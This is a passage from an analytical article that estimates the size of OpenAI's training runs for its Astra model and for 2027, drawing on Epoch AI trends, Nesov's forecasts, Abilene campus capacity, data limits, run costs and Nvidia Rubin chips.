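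The answer matters for run size because a model with few active parameters can't make good use of much pre-training compute. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would require about 1,700 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters, but about 140 trillion for one with the 1.2 trillion that Nesov considers ideal. The dispute was mostly about models before GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 and Astra each launched at a higher price per token than the flagship before it, which is weak evidence that OpenAI's models have grown.

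### Epoch AI's trends

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from the whole industry. In its median scenario, the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, and the hardware for it costs $200 billion by 2030. That cost reaches $1 trillion in the aggressive scenario. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then hold investment at about $30 billion per cluster. A later Epoch AI summary puts growth since 2020 at a factor of about five a year, with a range of four to six. It lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

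If the industry's largest training run grows 4.6 times a year from Grok 4, it will reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ at the end of 2027. The central estimate for Astra is a sixth of the September figure, and the top of its range is half that figure. A rival may have done a larger run, since the trend is for the whole industry, but OpenAI has fallen behind that pace. Its flagship runs grew about 25-fold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra, or 2.5 times a year. Even a run on the whole Abilene campus, finished in March 2027, would be below the trend unless it used the optimistic 8-bit speed.

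Part of the trend comes from longer runs. Epoch AI examined 38 large language models and found that training time had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, because beyond that a company would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. On that trend, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's median for the longest sensible run is 8.6 months, in which the whole Abilene campus would do about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16-bit speed. Astra's run was probably well short of that limit, unless Thompson's unsourced start date of January 2026 is right, in which case it took about eight months up to the model's release.

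Another part of the growth comes from larger sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for computing capacity in a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. Multiplying that by the 1.4-fold yearly growth from longer runs gives 4.6, the same as the trend in training compute. The match is partly luck, since the trends cover different periods. Still, it suggests that growth would slow to about 3.3 times a year once runs stop getting longer, unless companies used several sites at once or a larger share of each.

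Even growth of 3.3 times a year may be hard to sustain through 2027. In Epoch AI's list of sites, Colossus 2, in Tennessee, sets the record for the largest site in July 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The next record comes in October 2027, when Google's Goodnight site reaches 2 million. The trend would put the record close to 4 million by then. The list covers only known sites, so an unlisted one could fill the gap. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that Colossus 2 was still the largest in November 2026. Abilene, at 1.02 million, has never held the record.

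Lee's older forecast for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which OpenAI can also use, now looks too high. Lee expected the site to be able to do more than 225 runs of GPT-4's size every month by the end of 2027, or about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. At the ratio Lee used for Atlanta, that would take about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. The June 2026 list shows 890,000 in Wisconsin by February 2027, enough for about 55 such runs a month, and no later expansion.

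### Which projections events have tested

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs, and its analyst Josh You told Transformer that he expected no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

| Projection | Main assumption | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2025: "GPT-6" probably uses more compute than GPT-4.5 | Post-training alone can't keep growing as fast | Almost certainly correct |
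| You, 2025: no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027 | GPUs remain scarce | Unresolved; Astra may have come close |
| Nesov, 2025: Abilene can support 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁸ at 8-bit | 6,000–7,000 racks on one run | Campus slightly smaller; no such run announced |
| Nesov, 2025: 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027 | 5 GW of Rubin chips by early 2027 | Condition will not be met |
| Nesov, 2026: 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for models of 2026 | 300 MW at 40% of the 8-bit peak | Possible, but probably high for OpenAI |
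| Nesov, 2026: 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for models of 2027 | 1 GW at 40% of the 8-bit peak | Open |
| Epoch AI, May 2025: growth of 4.6 times a year | Investment keeps tripling | OpenAI below the trend; industry unclear |
| Epoch AI: runs stop getting longer around May 2027 | Chips and algorithms keep improving | Open |
| Epoch AI, June 2026: largest site doubles every seven months | Planned sites open on time | Roughly held until mid-2026; known sites fall behind in 2027 |

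SemiAnalysis has forecast OpenAI's total capacity, which limits the size of the next run but doesn't determine it. A commenter on Nesov's 2026 post quoted the firm's founder, Dylan Patel, as expecting Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 GW by the end of 2026 and OpenAI to have slightly more. Nesov replied that Patel's figures include the computing that cloud companies use to serve the models to their own customers, which he excludes from his own figure of 3–4 GW.

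### Huang's 400,000 GPUs

In early September 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, congratulated OpenAI on Astra and said 400,000 GPUs were coming online next. (*Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he had resigned by Nvidia's next earnings call, on November 17.) PC Gamer took the remark to mean hardware for whatever follows Astra. *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다* (박, 2026) notes that Huang gave no purpose or date for the GPUs and did not say whether they were for Astra.

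The number matches the planned size of the Abilene campus. The simplest reading is that Huang meant the finished campus, including the GPUs that had trained Astra. Oracle had delivered almost 300,000 GPUs by then, so only about 100,000 would have been new.

박 read the remark as 400,000 additional GPUs. If so, they would not all fit in Abilene, and OpenAI would be adding them at several sites. They are unlikely to be Rubin GPUs on one campus, because 400,000 of those would need 1.25 GW of IT power at Nesov's figure of 225 kilowatts per rack, and OpenAI's first Rubin site won't have that much until 2028.

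On either reading, Huang was describing a supply of hardware. GPUs that "come online" can serve users or run experiments, and Astra used only about a third of the GPUs that had arrived in Abilene by the time its run ended. The supply he described would make the run in the whole-campus calculation physically possible, but his remark adds little evidence that OpenAI plans one. Thompson's *GPT-6* lists a successor with the internal name "Bel", which he expects to be a later version of GPT-6, but gives no information about its hardware.

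### Why a run might fill the campus

In 2025, OpenAI could improve its models more cheaply by expanding post-training than by doing larger pre-training runs. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could improve a model so much that it would need only $20 million of pre-training to reach the same performance. As long as post-training was a small share of the total cost, OpenAI could triple its post-training spending repeatedly without adding much to the total.

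Companies can't keep favoring post-training over bigger base models indefinitely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training spending that started at $2 million would match the $200 million spent on pre-training after eight months, and tripling it again would cost another $400 million. At that point a bigger base model becomes attractive again. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made the same argument in a post quoted by Transformer, writing that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

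Astra supports this argument, since OpenAI trained it on more GPUs than any earlier model and credited pre-training as well as reinforcement learning. But a return to larger runs could happen in moderate steps, without a jump to 400,000 GPUs. Astra's use of about a quarter of the planned chips is consistent with that.

A campus-sized run would also take a smaller share of OpenAI's computing than a large run used to. When OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months, which Josh You said "would be pretty irresponsible". At the end of 2026 the whole Abilene campus makes up 15–20% of OpenAI's computing. Astra's GPUs were about 15% of the fleet at the start of the year, so if OpenAI was willing to commit that much to Astra, it could use the whole campus for its next model by committing a similar share.

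The comparison is less favorable if Astra only reached its full size in late May. The fleet had grown by then, so Astra's share of it would have been smaller, and a campus-sized run would be a bigger commitment than any OpenAI is known to have made.

The last argument is that OpenAI has no larger cluster of its own to wait for in the first half of 2027, since its first Rubin building should open in August. A 120-day run that started in December 2026 would end in April, leaving several months for reinforcement learning and testing before the newer chips could produce a rival model. Competitors could use the same window, because Colossus 2 and Meta's Prometheus site are about as large as Abilene. Astra fits this argument, because OpenAI did not wait for the campus to be finished. When the third building opened, 100,000 GPUs were probably most of those working there.

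### Why it might not

OpenAI has other uses for every GPU in Abilene, including experiments and serving users. Most of its research compute goes to experiments, which come before a large run and reduce the chance of wasting it. Harris describes a mode called Astra Ultrafast, which runs on Blackwell GPUs and produces text up to eight times faster than the standard mode. Faster serving usually means fewer users per GPU, so a popular fast mode would increase the demand for chips.

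Astra's run is good evidence for this side. By September, Oracle had handed over four more buildings than Astra needed, and Epoch AI believes that companies can, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run in progress. Huang's figure of "~100K+" suggests that OpenAI added few or none. OpenAI may have preferred not to disturb a working run, but it clearly had other uses for the remaining GPUs.

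Data could become a limit as well. Nesov assumes that a company has up to 200 trillion tokens of unique training data and that a model of the likely design learns best from about 120 tokens per active parameter. The data would then be just enough for a model with 1.67 trillion active parameters, and training it would take

6 × 1.67 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A run on the whole campus would exceed this limit, though a run on half of it would fit. The penalty would be mild at first. Nesov calculates that the ideal model for his run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 350 trillion tokens. He proposes making the model about a third larger and training it on the same data about 1.3 times. One commenter objected that nobody outside the companies knows how much data they have, since they can also use images, video and code from their own users. Under the same assumptions, Astra's pre-training would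 have needed only about 100 trillion tokens, too few to test the argument.

A larger model also costs more to run. Nesov's 2027 model has 3.8 trillion active parameters, nearly three times the 1.3 trillion in his 2026 model. If the cost of reading input rises in proportion, OpenAI would have to charge far more than it does for Astra or accept a lower margin. It already launched Astra at twice GPT-5.5's price for input tokens, so customers may not tolerate another large increase.

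Then there is the cost of failure. At $3 per GPU-hour, 90 days on the whole campus would cost

400,000 × 90 × 24 × $3 ≈ $2.6 billion,

or 8–10% of OpenAI's estimated research compute for 2026. Astra's run cost about $650 million. OpenAI could stop a bad run early and keep what it had saved, so it would rarely lose the full amount, but it would also lose months. Hardware trouble gets worse with size, because a job on 400,000 GPUs fails about four times as often as one on 100,000 if every GPU is equally reliable.

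GPT-4.5 shows that a training run can succeed technically and still disappoint. You believes that OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". OpenAI then built GPT-5 with less training compute. The pullback lasted about a year and a half, until Astra, so it is weak evidence against another large run. It is better evidence that OpenAI makes its models larger only when its post-training methods are ready for them.

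On balance, a run on about half the campus is more likely than one on all of it, and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is a reasonable estimate for OpenAI's largest run of 2027. OpenAI's budget suggests a similar figure. Its spending on computing is tripling every year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also estimates that each dollar of hardware buys about 1.35 times as much computing as a year before, so OpenAI would get about four times as much computing each year. If it gives its flagship run the same share of that computing as in 2026, the next one will be about four times the size of Astra's.

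That estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. OpenAI's slower historical growth rate of 2.5 times a year gives 1.3 × 10²⁷, and a 120-day run on the whole campus would reach 4 × 10²⁷.

### What Rubin chips would change in 2027

Nvidia featured its new rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in its November 2026 results, and TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* reports that racks are already running at Oracle, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave and Nebius. The first four supply OpenAI, but none of them has announced a Rubin cluster for OpenAI large enough for a flagship run.

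Rubin's speed advantage depends on numerical precision. By Nesov's figures, a Rubin GPU peaks at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, 3.5 times as many as a GPU in Abilene, but only about 1.6 times as many on 16-bit numbers. A Rubin rack also needs about 1.6 times as much power. Per megawatt, Rubin would therefore do about 2.2 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as Abilene's chips and no more 16-bit arithmetic. (Epoch AI's site estimates imply a smaller 8-bit gain, about 1.8 times.) OpenAI will benefit from Rubin in pre-training only if it can train well with numbers of 8 bits or fewer.

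The first Rubin building in Shackelford County should have about 308,000 H100-equivalents. At 20% of the 8-bit peak, close to what Nvidia's engineers achieved on Blackwell, a 90-day run there would do

308,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.20 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is almost twice the estimate for Astra, from a single building with two-thirds of the power. Actual utilization on Rubin is still unknown, and early software may be slow. OpenAI may have an advantage with software, since its inference lead, Philippe Tillet, told Harris that its models had become "exceptionally good at programming Blackwell and Rubin GPUs".

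The opening date determines whether such a run can finish in 2027. A 90-day run starting in August would end in November. Epoch AI's June list gave January as the building's start date, and in November Oracle expected to hand over its first Rubin racks within weeks, so part of the building may be usable well before August. The third building should follow by mid-November 2027. A 90-day run on all three could reach 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP but would not finish until February 2028. Epoch AI's list also includes a Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, owned by the Emirati company G42. That campus would grow from 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 to 2 million in January 2028, too late for a 2027 run at that size.

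Nesov expects companies to keep pre-training on Blackwell through the models of 2028 and to need Rubin for pre-training only after that. He thinks Rubin matters more for serving. A model has to fit in the memory of a few racks to answer quickly, and he puts the limit at about 27 trillion total parameters for GB200 racks and 83 trillion for Rubin. His 2027 model, trained on the whole Abilene campus, would have about 30 trillion, slightly over the limit for the GB200 racks that trained it. Rubin would also cut the cost of computation by a factor of about 1.8, so the model's nearly threefold increase in active parameters would make processing input only about 60% more expensive.

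If OpenAI uses its first Rubin racks to serve users, it could still increase the size of its training runs, because this would free some of the older GPUs in Abilene for training.
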